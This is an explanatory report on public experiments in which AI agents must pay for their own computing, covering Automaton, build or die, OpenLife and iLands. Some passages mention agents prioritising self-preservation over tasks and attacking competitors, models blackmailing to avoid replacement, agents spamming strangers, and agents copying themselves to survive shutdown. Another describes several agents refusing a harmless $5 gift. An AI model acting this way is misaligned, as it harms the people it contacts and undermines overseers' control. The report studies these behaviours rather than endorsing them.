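# Public experiments in which AI agents must pay for their own computing

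## What AI survival economies are and what they set out to test

An AI survival economy is an arrangement in which an AI agent pays its running costs out of its own balance and stops when the balance is empty, so it has to bring in money to keep running. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can browse the web, write and run programs, send email or move money, then look at the result and choose a next step. Each pass through the loop costs money because the model runs on expensive hardware. Normally the agent's operator, the person or organisation that launches the agent and can change or halt it, pays that bill.

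Since late 2024, researchers, companies and hobbyists have put AI agents on the public internet and made them pay for their own computing. They have done so with large numbers of agents since February 2026. In the full version of this arrangement, an agent holds funds it can spend, pays its running costs from them, and stops when they run out. It operates on the open internet, where outsiders can watch it and where its emails and posts reach people who never agreed to take part.

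An experiment is of a different kind if the agents' earnings don't determine whether they keep running. In the AI Village, a public project, a group of agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals such as organising a park cleanup or competing to sell merchandise. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that they run for four hours each weekday, so they stop on schedule however much they have earned.

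Some trials are tiny. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published in September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The sender described having a rented server, a wallet holding $4.75, a metered model budget and 24 hours to turn that into $10. The email is the only evidence for these claims.

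The word "token" has two unrelated meanings, and many of these experiments involve both. A model token is the unit of text by which providers meter and bill the use of a language model, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent that rereads its notes, makes a plan and calls a tool can use thousands of them each time it runs. The resulting bill, the inference cost, is usually its largest expense. The platform build or die let anyone launch an agent with a deposit. Its paper *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) puts the running cost of a lightly active agent on a cheap model at $3 to $15 a month, and that of a busy agent on an expensive model at $200 to $2,000.

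A crypto token is a tradable asset on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers jointly maintain. A memecoin is a crypto token with no business behind it, so its price depends almost entirely on attention. A stablecoin is a crypto token whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed to a currency, usually at one US dollar. Agents on build or die take payment in a stablecoin called USDC.

A wallet is the set of cryptographic keys that control funds on a blockchain, and whoever holds the keys can spend the funds. A program can generate a wallet in moments, without a bank or proof of identity, which largely explains why so many of these projects run on crypto. Base, a blockchain that several of them use, offers developers a ready-made kit that gives agents a wallet, a way to prove identity, and a protocol for paying per request. But crypto is not essential. The company Bottleneck Labs gave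 its agents ordinary bank accounts, and the iLands platform keeps balances in its own credits, which it also calls tokens but this report calls credits.

### The main experiments

The AI researcher Andy Ayrey conceived Truth Terminal, the earliest project in the table, as performance art. It was a language model with an account on the social network X, not really a survival economy. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that it asked for money and got $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. The paper is mainly about Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team of Phala Network, a decentralised computing network, launched on 25 December 2024. Each Spore.fun agent issued a memecoin and paid for its computing from the proceeds.

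The 2026 wave began in February with Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program that anyone can install. It gives each new agent a wallet, which the agent's creator funds, and the agent spends the money until it runs out. At about the same time, build or die was selling a hosted version of the idea; its public list of dead agents, *The Graveyard*, includes one from 27 February. In late March, a group in Japan started OpenLife, a research project with six agents, described in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026).

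Bottleneck Labs ran its two trials in the summer. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first, which had one agent, and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the second, which had seven. The start-up PawLogic then launched iLands, by far the largest experiment, and announced it in *iLands launches* (2026). By 25 September the platform displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). By then many people knew of iLands only through its agents' unsolicited emails. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) and Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) describe these emails from the recipients' point of view.

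The table relies on the operators' own accounts, except in its first two rows, which follow Hu and Rong.

| Experiment and operator | Date | Starting money | Who pays for computing | What ends a run | What is public | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal (Andy Ayrey) | 2024 | $50,000 in Bitcoin, received after launch | No charge to its funds reported | No rule reported | Posts on X | Running costs on its balance; stop at zero |
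| Spore.fun (Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team) | December 2024 | Proceeds of the agent's own memecoin | The agent, from those proceeds | Self-destruction if the memecoin does not reach a $500,000 valuation in a set time | Posts on X; blockchain transactions | Stop at zero: a market valuation decides instead |
| Automaton (Conway Research wrote it; whoever installs it operates it) | February 2026 | Whatever the creator deposits | The agent | A balance of zero | Source code; the agent's identity on a blockchain | None, by design |
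| build or die (the platform and its users) | By February 2026; first season now over | A deposit, about $15 for the highest-spending agents | The agent, from the deposit | Zero balance and 24 hours without a top-up, or a decision by the user | Live balances, spending, activity, epitaphs | None |
| OpenLife (Masumori and colleagues) | From late March 2026 | $600; from 9 May an allowance of $15 a day | The agent, from a budget the researchers supply | An empty budget, until the allowance began | Agents' websites, writings and posts on X | Stop at zero, in practice, since 9 May |
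| Bottleneck Labs, first run | July 2026 | $350 | The operator | A 24-hour limit | A written account afterwards | Running costs on its balance; stop at zero |
| Bottleneck Labs, second run | August 2026 | $300 for each of seven agents | The operator | A 72-hour limit; the operator halted two agents early | Full traces afterwards | Running costs on its balance; stop at zero |
| iLands (PawLogic and its users) | July 2026 | A stock of credits | The agent, from credits that users mostly buy | Dormancy at zero, until someone adds credits | An app open to anyone; a running count of agents | None, though dormancy is reversible |

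The Bottleneck Labs runs show why it matters who pays for the model. In the second run, each agent started with $300, and inference came to about $2,800, or $400 per agent on average. If the company had charged inference to the agents' accounts, the average agent would have run out of money before its 72 hours were up. The agents finished with a combined $1,740 of their original $2,100, a modest loss only because it excludes inference.

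The numbers from a public experiment can also be wrong. One OpenLife agent, sami, blogs as samiopenlife, and its post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* gives its budget as $30 a day. Masumori and colleagues put the allowance at $15. The agent's total is exactly 79 times 30, so it probably multiplied the two numbers instead of taking the total from a ledger.

People launch these agents for five reasons, often several at once, and a result relevant to one reason can be irrelevant to another.

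### Whether an agent can pay for itself

Conway Research, which observes that an agent can already pay for computing, asks this question most directly: "what if it can pay for its own compute?" Its definition of an automaton includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The front page of build or die, *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, states the same rule in something like a line of code, in which an agent lives if it earns more than it spends and otherwise dies.

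To support itself, an agent would have to take in at least as much as it spends, for long enough that the first deposit no longer matters, and from buyers who want what it sells. The last condition is the hardest to judge. Top-ups from the operator plainly do not count. Money from speculators who buy a linked memecoin probably should not either, since they are betting on what other speculators will do. Payments between agents on one platform are weaker evidence than they seem. On build or die, every agent began with somebody's deposit, and the busiest success story on the front page, an agent called theking, had 49 paid calls in 26 days, all of them between agents. Some people also pay because an agent that needs money is a curiosity. Newmoney, a Greek business site, relays iLands' account of a user who gave an agent $50 to describe what existing as an AI agent is like. That income does extend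 the agent's life, but it may stop once such agents are common.

The results would suggest a negative answer if one agent after another ran out of funds, across different models and levels of spending, with no trend towards covering costs.

Conway Research and build or die both decided in advance what happens to an agent when its balance reaches zero. Neither said how many agents would have to survive, or for how long, to show that the idea works. This matters when agents are cheap to launch, because a few out of thousands will survive by luck, and those are the ones people hear about. Publishing the number of dead agents helps correct for this, and build or die deserves credit for doing so (66 at the last count seen). Some of its entries are labeled "user killed", though, so a listed agent didn't necessarily run out of money.

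### Whether an agent can run a business

Bottleneck Labs asked whether an agent with some money, its own machine and a single day to work could "run a profitable startup". In the first experiment, the company gave an agent a working iPhone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business as much as possible. In the second, each agent started without a business and was told to make as much money as it could.

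This question and the first can have different answers. An agent with very low costs might pay for itself by selling some trivial service, without doing anything a manager would recognise as running a company. An agent could also run a good business while its operator pays for the model, much as an employer pays for an employee's desk. Evidence in favour would be revenue from strangers that exceeds all costs, including inference, and customers who stay after discounts end.

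Bottleneck Labs recorded users and balances at the start of the first run, which allows a before-and-after comparison, but it named no target. Very few human founders would show a profit within the trials' time limits of one day or three, so failure is weak evidence that agents cannot do it, though success would have been impressive. The trials also lacked a useful comparison with a person given the same $350 and the same app. The second prompt ordered the agents to make money immediately, which favours quick cash over anything that takes a month to build, so some of what they did may reflect the order more than their ability.

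Kaixin Tang, PawLogic's founder, argues more broadly for using markets as tests. He says a benchmark can check an answer against a rubric, but "An economy tells you whether anyone paid, returned, or built on the result." He grants that the signal is noisy. It is noisier still when the agent's own user pays, because a user who buys credits for a favourite character is not judging its work. Inc. Russia, summarising a report in the journal *Nature*, attributes to Tang an estimate that users still buy about 80% of the credits that agents run on.

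### Whether self-maintenance yields lifelike behaviour

OpenLife comes out of artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems to study what life is. Masumori and colleagues start from the theory of autopoiesis, developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. According to this theory, what makes something alive is an organisation of processes that keeps producing itself, whatever it is made of. Later theorists added that such a system has a stake in what happens to it. Food is good for a bacterium, and poison bad, because of how they affect its survival. A thermostat has no comparable stake, since someone else chose the temperature. Masumori and colleagues base their working definition on this tradition, and hold that an agent has lifelike autonomy to the extent that its own activity contributes to its continued existence.

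Earlier researchers pursued this mostly in closed worlds, where they fixed the rules and the flow of resources in advance. Hu and Rong describe how small self-copying programs in two classic systems, Tierra and Avida, evolved parasites and other clever tricks for a while, but produced little that was new once they had exhausted what their simple surroundings allowed. Spore.fun's premise was that a live market with real traders would keep supplying novelty. Masumori and colleagues take a related approach that focuses less on breeding. Language-model agents can now reach websites, payment services and people, so a researcher can place one in the real social and economic world and see whether it persists. They call this programme "open-world artificial life".

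OpenLife gives its agent a budget because a language model otherwise has nothing to lose. It has no body to feed, and each session starts without memory of the one before. OpenLife therefore keeps the agent's memories in files outside the model and debits the budget for every call. When the budget is empty, the agent can no longer pay and halts, which counts as operational death. Masumori and colleagues call this a metabolism. The analogy has some merit, because the budget makes actions good or bad for the agent without a task from outside: waking up every five minutes for no reason is bad for it, and selling something is good. The researchers also assigned no task and used no numerical score, since either would have brought back the outside objective they were trying to remove.

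In an earlier simulation, Masumori and Ikegami found that language-model agents short of resources could put self-preservation ahead of their assigned tasks and even attack competitors. Safety researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have reported models that resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Masumori and colleagues read such findings "constructively", suggesting that agents may lack a place to act for their own persistence more than they lack the impulse to do so.

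One obvious objection is that a language model has read so much about creatures struggling to stay alive that it may imitate them when told it is one, whether or not the budget affects its behavior. OpenLife gave its agents a similar description. The project runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose standard instructions said that the agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed that clause and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues concede that they cannot cleanly separate emergent behavior from the effects of the new description.

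One can also doubt that the agents' metabolism is much like a biological one. It is a ledger rule that the people who wrote it can waive, as they more or less did on 9 May when the daily allowance began, whereas nobody can waive a bacterium's need for energy. On the other hand, many organisms depend on others for food, and Masumori and colleagues propose a way of studying the question without claiming autopoiesis or full autonomy for their agents.

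The most helpful evidence would come from comparing two groups of agents with the same model, memory and instructions, where only one group pays for its computing. If only the paying agents save, change strategy and grow apart from one another, the budget is affecting their behavior. Diaries about mortality are not evidence of such an effect if both groups write them. OpenLife had no second group. Masumori and colleagues call the deployment "a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment" and defend their approach of building a system, watching where it fails, and then building what it turned out to need. That is a reasonable way to explore, but they named no result in advance that would have counted against the idea. Spore.fun did set a number, the $500,000 valuation at which an agent may reproduce. But that number determines which agents breed, and traders' enthusiasm for a memecoin seems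 a poor measure of whether evolution is still producing anything new.

### How an agent treats people when money is at stake

The maker of build or die told readers of Product Hunt, a site for new software, that the project came from wanting to see what happens when agents face "real money and real consequences". Bottleneck Labs gives a similar motive at the start of its second post. Masumori and colleagues are interested in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act compatibly with what people want. They argue that dependence would make an agent safer, because an agent that relies on a budget, on platforms, on human oversight and on recognition from other agents can keep going only by staying on decent terms with all of them. The simulation in which hungry agents attacked their competitors, by two members of the same group, suggests the opposite.

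Learning anything from an agent's conduct requires rules written before the run, and some operators wrote them. Every automaton has a fixed constitution that forbids spam, scams and deception and requires the agent to accept death rather than do harm. The agent that wrote to Schneier listed three rules: it must not use its operator's identity, forge documents or bypass identity checks, or claim to be human. Anyone with the logs could check an agent's conduct against such rules.

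Even if an agent broke a rule, that would not show that the threat of running out of money was the cause. Evidence for that would require poor agents to break rules more often than well-funded agents with the same job. Some of the Bottleneck Labs agents spammed strangers even though they did not have to pay for inference. None of the accounts behind the table describes such a comparison.

### Whether the product or the spectacle sells

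"The economic constraint is the entire product," build or die tells its customers, and on Product Hunt it invited them to watch an agent work or watch it die. Because an agent's death is part of the show, the project can succeed even when its agents fail. A better test is whether people keep paying to launch and watch agents once the novelty has gone. The signs are mixed at best, since the first season is offline and the company now asks visitors on its front page, "Worth another season?" The company also claims that its agents finish work faster than the same model on a subscription without a kill switch. It gives no figures for this, though it could easily check by comparing two matched groups of agents.

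PawLogic hopes to sell both its app and the records of its agents' decisions. The records include the information and assets each agent had, the choice it made and the result. The company plans to use them to retrain the underlying models and eventually to build what it calls a live world model, which would predict how a population of agents will respond to a rule change, such as a new limit on transfers, before anyone imposes it. PawLogic describes this predictive part as a longer-term project. A fair test would be to publish a forecast before a rule change and check whether it beats a simple guess, but the company has announced no such test.

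The app's large number of agents shows that people will create one, but getting them to pay is harder. Tang's 80% figure is more informative. Users buying most of the credits is good for PawLogic's sales, but it weakens the case that its agents can support themselves.

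## How a balance keeps an agent running

A survival economy needs a mechanism that links an agent's balance to whether it keeps running. The Automaton's is the easiest to examine because Conway Research published the code. Sigil Wen, the company's founder, announced the Automaton on 17 February 2026, and that same week Christopher (2026) pointed out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that none of its parts was new. Conway Research had combined wallets, which agents already had, with an existing protocol for paying over the web and scheduled wake-ups, which OpenClaw had already made normal for agents.

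### One cycle of the Automaton

When a creator first starts the program, a setup routine generates a wallet. The new agent then signs in to Conway Cloud, the company's hosting service, using the wallet's keys instead of a name and password, and receives a credential for buying computing. The routine also asks the creator for a name, the creator's own wallet address, and a "genesis prompt", which tells the agent what to do. In principle, the agent needs nothing more from a person after that.

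From then on the program repeats a loop that Conway Research summarises as think, act, observe. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program starts every turn by giving it text with the agent's identity, its credit balance, its survival tier (a grade that depends on the balance) and the history so far. The model then picks a tool. It can run commands on a Linux machine, read and write files, put a service on the web, register a domain name or send money over a blockchain. The program carries out the choice and adds the result to the history, and the next turn begins. An agent with $3 left might, for instance, check whether anyone has paid for the web service it built yesterday, find that nobody has, and use the next turn to rewrite the sales page. It pays for both turns whether or not the new page attracts customers.

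The balance affects the agent partly as a number in that text, which the model can take seriously or ignore like anything else it reads. But ordinary accounting code outside the model also checks the balance and changes what the agent can do, and that works even if the model pays no attention. Conway Research divides balances into four tiers:

| Tier | What changes |
|---|---|
| normal | The agent has all its abilities, a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale) and a fast heartbeat |
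| low_compute | The program switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops tasks that can wait |
| critical | The agent uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
| dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

Conway Research's description gives no dollar figures for the boundaries. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis presented as the work of an agent on Conway Cloud, says that low-compute mode starts at $1 and that the agent sends distress signals below 10 cents. The agent had about $7.61 when it wrote the post, which is the only evidence for these numbers. Tiphis also claims more than 230 hours of operation and more than 160 turns, or roughly one turn every hour and a half, so an agent like this is asleep much of the time.

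The tiers make an agent's money last longer, but they give it a weaker model just when it most needs a good idea. Tiphis puts the saving from a smaller model at about 90% of inference cost. If inference makes up four-fifths of an agent's spending, that saving makes the remaining money last three to four times as long. But an agent that couldn't find customers with a frontier model will probably not find them with a weaker one, so I expect the tiers to delay a halt more often than they prevent one.

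The tier also depends on which balance the program checks. Conway Research bases it on prepaid computing credit, which is separate from the stablecoins in the agent's wallet. By that description, an agent could hold money and still drop a tier until it buys more credit. *ironclad-schedule*, a code library for a different agent runtime that uses similar tier names, combines the two balances to set the tier.

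The agent can sleep between turns, and the heartbeat ensures that it wakes again. In the Automaton, the heartbeat is a background program that runs scheduled jobs, such as health checks and credit monitoring, while the main loop is idle. These jobs don't necessarily need the model, so they can be cheap. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, each beat on that platform is a scheduled turn of the agent itself. The user therefore pays for inference even if the agent wakes up and finds nothing to do. Christopher warns that leaving such an agent running overnight on an expensive model can lead to a much larger bill than the user intended.

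Choosing the interval between heartbeats is therefore one of the most important decisions about an agent's spending, and often the agent makes it. An automaton can change its heartbeat schedule and most of its source code, although the program logs each change and the creator has the right to inspect it. build or die also lets its agents decide when to wake, which model to use and which tools to call.

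### Break-even and runway

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a break-even condition for an agent without top-ups, over some chosen period such as a day or a week:

> expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Tools are outside services the agent pays for, and cloud is the rent for a server and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving crypto. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts. An agent that needs three attempts to fill in a form pays for all three, so two agents can have very different costs even if they use the same model at the same price.

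Leaving out a term can change the result completely. In Bottleneck Labs' second run, the agents' loss looked modest because it excluded the cost of inference. Qu and colleagues leave out the time of any people who help, which is reasonable because they are defining an agent that needs no help, but most of the agents in these experiments do need some.

Expected revenue is an average over good and bad periods, so an agent that only just meets the condition can still run out of money in a bad week if its balance is small. If its gains and losses are random and average out to zero, it is certain to run out eventually, just as a gambler with limited money is certain to go broke playing a fair game for long enough. A regular surplus gives the agent a chance of lasting indefinitely, and a reserve, which Qu and colleagues also include in their design, lets it survive longer.

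For an agent that has not reached break-even, the useful number is its runway, the time it can go on at its present net spending:

> runway in days = balance ÷ (daily spending − daily income)

As income approaches spending, the divisor approaches zero and the runway grows without limit, which is the break-even condition again.

*I Was Born With $30 and a 25-Day Countdown* (solido, 2026), a post in the voice of an agent, describes how someone gave the agent $30 on 2 April and told it to "live freely". The agent puts the cost of each waking at $0.05. Waking once an hour, it spends $1.20 a day, so with no income its $30 lasts 25 days. It had started by waking every five minutes, which at the same price would have cost $14.40 a day and used up the $30 in 50 hours. The agent reports that until it switched to hourly waking, 85% of its budget went on "just existing", meaning that it woke up, found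 no tasks and went back to sleep.

The 85% can't be a share of the $30, because the agent also estimates that it had $29.60 left after its first day. Perhaps it means 85% of the 40 cents or so that it had spent by then. In a reply to a reader under the post, the agent says that it runs on a Mac and uses a free version of a model called Qwen. It still puts the price of a waking at five cents, without explaining what the five cents pay for. If no company was billing for those wakings, the countdown was a rule that somebody made up and could drop at no cost.

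The agent had built a program for checking websites and hoped to sell it for $19. One sale would have paid for nearly 16 more days of running, before fees. But the agent couldn't list the program on Gumroad, the online shop it had chosen, or accept money, so its income would stay at zero until a person helped.

Waking an agent can cost very little. On build or die, the eight agents that had spent the most had used $51.73 over 3,268 wakings, or about 1.6 cents each time. One of them, url-monitor, checks whether websites are online. It had spent $7.65 in 37 days, about 21 cents a day. If it received no money beyond its listed deposit of $15.00 and earned nothing, the remaining $7.35 would last another five weeks at that rate. It charges one cent for an instant check, so it would need around 21 paid checks a day to break even. Qu and colleagues mention a cost of about a dollar an hour for agents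 on a cheap model under some configurations. An agent running around the clock at that rate would spend $24 a day, more than a hundred times as much as url-monitor.

With differences this large, the balance alone is a poor guide to how close an agent is to stopping. Five dollars would run url-monitor for more than three weeks, but it would run an agent that costs a dollar an hour for only five hours. build or die therefore grades its agents by runway. An agent is "thriving" with weeks of runway, "stable" with at least three days, in "warning" below three days and "critical" below one. This seems better to me than a threshold in dollars, but it is reliable only if the agent keeps spending at its recent rate, and an agent with an ambitious new plan can go from stable to critical in an afternoon.

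### Who can spend the money

The simplest arrangement is to keep the wallet's keys on the agent's own machine, so that it can pay without asking anyone. But anyone else who can read the files on that machine can presumably spend the money too, such as the creator who installed the program, a hosting company or an intruder. Conway Research calls its agents "sovereign", but an agent whose creator can empty its wallet isn't sovereign in any strong sense. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program runs in it and keep secrets from the machine's owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields can serve each other, likens such a device to a black box that reveals only selected data. If the keys are inside it, the creator can't simply copy them.

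A bank account or card works differently, because the bank wants a person or a company as the customer. Bottleneck Labs used ordinary bank accounts, and solido's agent depended on somebody else's account with an online shop. The human owner can usually set a limit, look at the statements and cut the agent off. This is good for safety, but it means the agent's independence depends partly on the owner's permission. On platforms such as iLands and build or die, the balance is an entry in the company's books, and the company subtracts the agent's costs from it.

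Conway Research wanted to remove the human customer altogether. Conway Cloud sells servers and model access for stablecoins, without an account or an identity check. In February, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether this worked at any meaningful scale. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen from the same week, reports that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time and that the agents used them up within minutes. Although the agents could pay without a bank card, the service still depended at that point on Wen's personal credit cards, which he had maxed out trying to keep up with demand.

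Agents that hold stablecoins often pay by x402, a protocol named after 402, the web status code reserved for "payment required". On build or die, an agent called bridge-tracker uses it to sell data about transfers between blockchains at one cent a call. A buyer, which may be another agent, sends an ordinary web request. The server returns code 402 and a machine-readable message with the price, the wallet address to pay and the blockchain to use. The buyer's program pays one cent in USDC to that address and repeats the request, and the server returns the data. Neither side needs an account with the other. The blockchain's public record of the transfer serves as a receipt. Build or die records the sale in the agent's revenue ledger and takes no commission.

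This makes very small sales practical. Few people would type in a card number to buy something for one cent, and card fees would usually be larger than the price. However, the receipt proves only that money moved, not that the data were correct or that anybody wanted them. Blockchain payments are also irreversible, so an agent that buys something worthless can't ask a bank for its money back.

### Eleven agents and a $5 gift

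An agent with a way to pay may still refuse to use it. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues describe offering eleven agents a prepaid card with $5 on it as a thank-you present. They wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a venue for humorous computer science, but the card and the donations were real. Each agent got the same message, which gave the card number and a researcher's name and address for the checkout form, and invited the agent to do whatever it wanted with the money as long as it spent it. The message did not suggest a purchase or mention charity.

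Seven of the agents refused. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT 5.1, told the researchers to freeze the card because its details had leaked. An agent running Minimax 2.5 concluded that the gift was a scam involving a stolen card. The version of Claude that works inside Chrome cited a rule that forbids entering card numbers into websites even with the user's permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also refused, but the researchers had launched it from the folder that held their draft, and it guessed that it was in an experiment. An eighth agent, OpenAI's browser agent in a private window, seemed willing but then stalled.

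The other three trials ended in donations. Codex with a newer model, GPT 5.3, chose the Wikimedia Foundation and then asked the researchers to fill in the donation form. This took 15 minutes of a postdoc's time, which Cesarano and colleagues value at about $10, twice the amount of the gift. The break-even condition leaves out this kind of human help. ChatGPT's browser agent made the other two donations. Using a security researcher's account, with access to its memory of him, it chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and explained that the choice suited his field. With memory switched off, it chose the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

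Cesarano and colleagues classify both of these donations as full automation, but they count two fully autonomous donations in their introduction and only one at the start of their results. The agent that gave to the Electronic Frontier Foundation filled in the form and then asked whether it should press the button, and the researchers told it to go ahead. They report no such question for the Médecins Sans Frontières donation, so that one is more likely to have been made without help.

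Their table lists one trial for each setup, so seven out of eleven is weak evidence of how often agents in general would refuse. They are also wrong to believe that theirs was the first experiment to give agents direct access to real funds, since Spore.fun's agents were paying for computing from late 2024. The agents in their experiment had no running costs to cover, so they lost nothing by refusing.

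Several agents refused because they objected to handling a person's card details, and some added that an AI has no use for a gift. An agent with its own wallet wouldn't need those details and might hesitate less, but Cesarano and colleagues didn't test that. They contrast their result with Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude buy stock and set prices for a small shop. Because models from the same family ran a business there but turned down $5 in the researchers' experiment, the researchers conclude that the ability to spend depends on who deploys the model and what tools they build around it. I think that is mostly right. Operators of the survival economies give agents the means to pay and tell them that spending is part of the job, so what looks like financial initiative may be due in large part to the setup.

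### What a wallet adds

Allen and colleagues see some promise in crypto payments for agents because the fees are low and an agent can hold an account without a human owner. But they argue that crypto developers have mostly shown that such payments are possible, and now need quantitative evidence that they are better than payments through ordinary financial companies. They also list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, though they leave the question of which dangers are realistic to further research.

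A wallet automates an agent's payments, but it doesn't make the model better at working out what people would buy, which is usually the harder problem for an agent with a shrinking balance. It doesn't make the agent hard to stop either. Qu and colleagues describe a stage at which an agent covers all its costs but still runs on one host or through one account, and they note that whoever shuts down that host can disable the agent whatever its balance. To survive such a shutdown, the agent would have to copy itself to other machines, which takes much more than a wallet.

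On build or die, an agent's wallet is separate from its machine. When an agent dies permanently, the platform releases the machine but preserves the wallet, and someone can still move any money left in it.

### What it means for an agent to die

"Death" refers to several different events in these projects. For an automaton, it means only that the loop stops. Much of what distinguishes one automaton from another is stored in files, including a document called SOUL.md in which the agent describes who it is becoming, a database of its past activity, and a history of the changes it has made to its own code. Conway Research's description doesn't mention erasing these files when the money runs out. The creator can add five dollars to the agent's balance with the command `fund 5.00`, which could presumably bring back a stopped agent if its files are still there.

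An agent's death is more final on build or die. When its balance runs out, the owner has 24 hours to top it up, during which the agent can't wake and its paid services stop responding. After that, the platform releases the agent's virtual machine and turns its profile into a permanent memorial, with its posts and statistics still public. The platform marks such agents "budget exhausted". In the May entries, one called spainer had lasted 195 wakings and one called base-bridge had lasted 950. The owner can no longer refill these agents, but could launch a new one with the same goal and model and whatever the old one published.

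The memory loss is also less severe than the agents' own writing suggests. Solido's agent describes running out of money as "Not sleep. Not dreams. Just nothing." But it starts every session with no memory of the last one and has to read its diary to find out what it was doing. An empty balance only makes the gap between sessions longer, and if someone pays after a month, the next session will read the same diary. Agents can also stop for reasons unrelated to money and later resume. The post mentions that sami, one of the OpenLife agents, was once out of action for seven hours because its alarm broke, while it still had hundreds of dollars, and then carried on.

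Reversible halts are reasonable, since deleting the files would be wasteful and researchers may want to study an agent after it has stopped. But they are a problem when operators present survival as a test of whether an agent can support itself. If the owner can refill the balance, an agent's age partly reflects the owner's patience or fondness for it. People are also more likely to rescue an agent that is entertaining or seems close to success, so the survivors will look more impressive than the full group of agents launched.

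Even without refills, an agent may last a long time only because it spends little. One that woke once a month and did nothing would outlast most busy agents. At 37 days, url-monitor had used about half its listed deposit, so it could have reached that age without any customers.

Start-ups also raise new money when they run short, and nobody considers that a failure, but their accounts record investment separately from sales. Operators could do the same for agents by recording both the day the agent actually halted and the day its original deposit plus any money earned from outside customers would have run out. If solido's agent earned nothing and received another $30 on day 20, it could run until day 50 at the same rate of spending, but it would still have failed the test of paying its own way on day 25.

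## Whether agents earn enough to pay for themselves

None of the projects discussed here has documented an agent that covered its running costs with money from outside customers. In the survival economies with the best records of income, agents earned at most a few dollars from customers, while many cost dollars a day to run. It is harder to tell why, because a weak model, an expensive model or a website that blocks agents could each leave an agent with no money.

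### Six agents and a $5 sale

OpenLife has the fullest record. Masumori and colleagues describe about twelve weeks of the project, from late March to mid-June 2026, and it was still running when they wrote. Its six agents were sami and uro (both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6), liv and ne (both using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), me (using OpenAI's GPT 5.4), and nyx (using Gemma 4, a smaller model that ran locally). A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to code and settings under human oversight and did not have to support itself.

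The software around each model stores memories as a network of short statements, and a language model links related statements and rates how strong each link is. Background programs turn recent events into lessons that the agent reads each time it starts running. Other programs suggest what the agent could do next, or build a skill it lacks or ask a human to build it. The memory design also saves money by using fewer tokens. In a small test with twelve questions, looking up an answer in the network took 721 tokens per question, compared with 20,226 when the model had to read an index of the whole memory.

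The starting balance was $600, with no refills planned. No agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so on 9 May the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues do not say whether these sums are for each agent or for all six. Their wording suggests that each agent had its own balance, and sami also describes a daily budget as its own on its blog, but neither is conclusive. By mid-June the researchers had supplied roughly $1,100 if the agents shared the money, or about $6,700 if each had its own.

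Around day 79, sami collected its writing in a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, enough to run sami for eight hours at $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned outside any task they had assigned. In the title of its blog post, sami claimed to have earned $50 by day 79, before the book sold. Both accounts could be true if the $50 came from an assigned task, but sami seems to have misstated its spending in the same title, so the paper is the more reliable source.

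The researchers helped keep the agents running by creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes the agents asked for, though they didn't direct day-to-day activity. They argue that they were standing in for online services that agents can't yet use alone. That seems fair for creating accounts but less so for repairs, because a business that relies on unpaid engineering work is leaving out one of its costs.

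Unprompted activity rose after the researchers removed the instruction against self-preservation, but other changes they made at around the same time could also explain the rise. They removed a habit of staying silent when idle, merged each agent's separate chats into one record, and relabelled "Assistant" and "User" in the transcripts as "Self" and "Other". They counted a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. An agent that no longer has to stay silent when idle will, almost by definition, send more of these messages, whatever else has changed.

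The extra activity didn't pay. Uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, liv made animations out of text characters, and all six agents posted on X. Their mass posting drew little response, and somebody dismissed it as "slop". The agents then moved towards essays and closer contact with fewer people. Their self-directed writing also came to differ more between agents, although their conversation on Discord did not.

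The agents were easy to fool at first. One of them, Liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Afterwards the agents started to record how much they trusted each contact, and when one agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others got a warning. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to escape containment or seize resources, but they don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, since they were watching closely and could halt any agent.

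### Sales of a cent or two

When the maker of build or die presented the platform on Product Hunt, users had launched 23 agents and 13 of them were dead. One had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another built 35 browser games to try to earn revenue. These are the maker's figures from early in the first season. The platform's list of dead agents later grew to 66.

One agent, launched to trade crypto, built a service to sell trading signals at two cents a call and emailed another agent to offer it. The maker says this cost 47 cents. The agent would have needed 24 sales to recover that, and the maker doesn't mention any.

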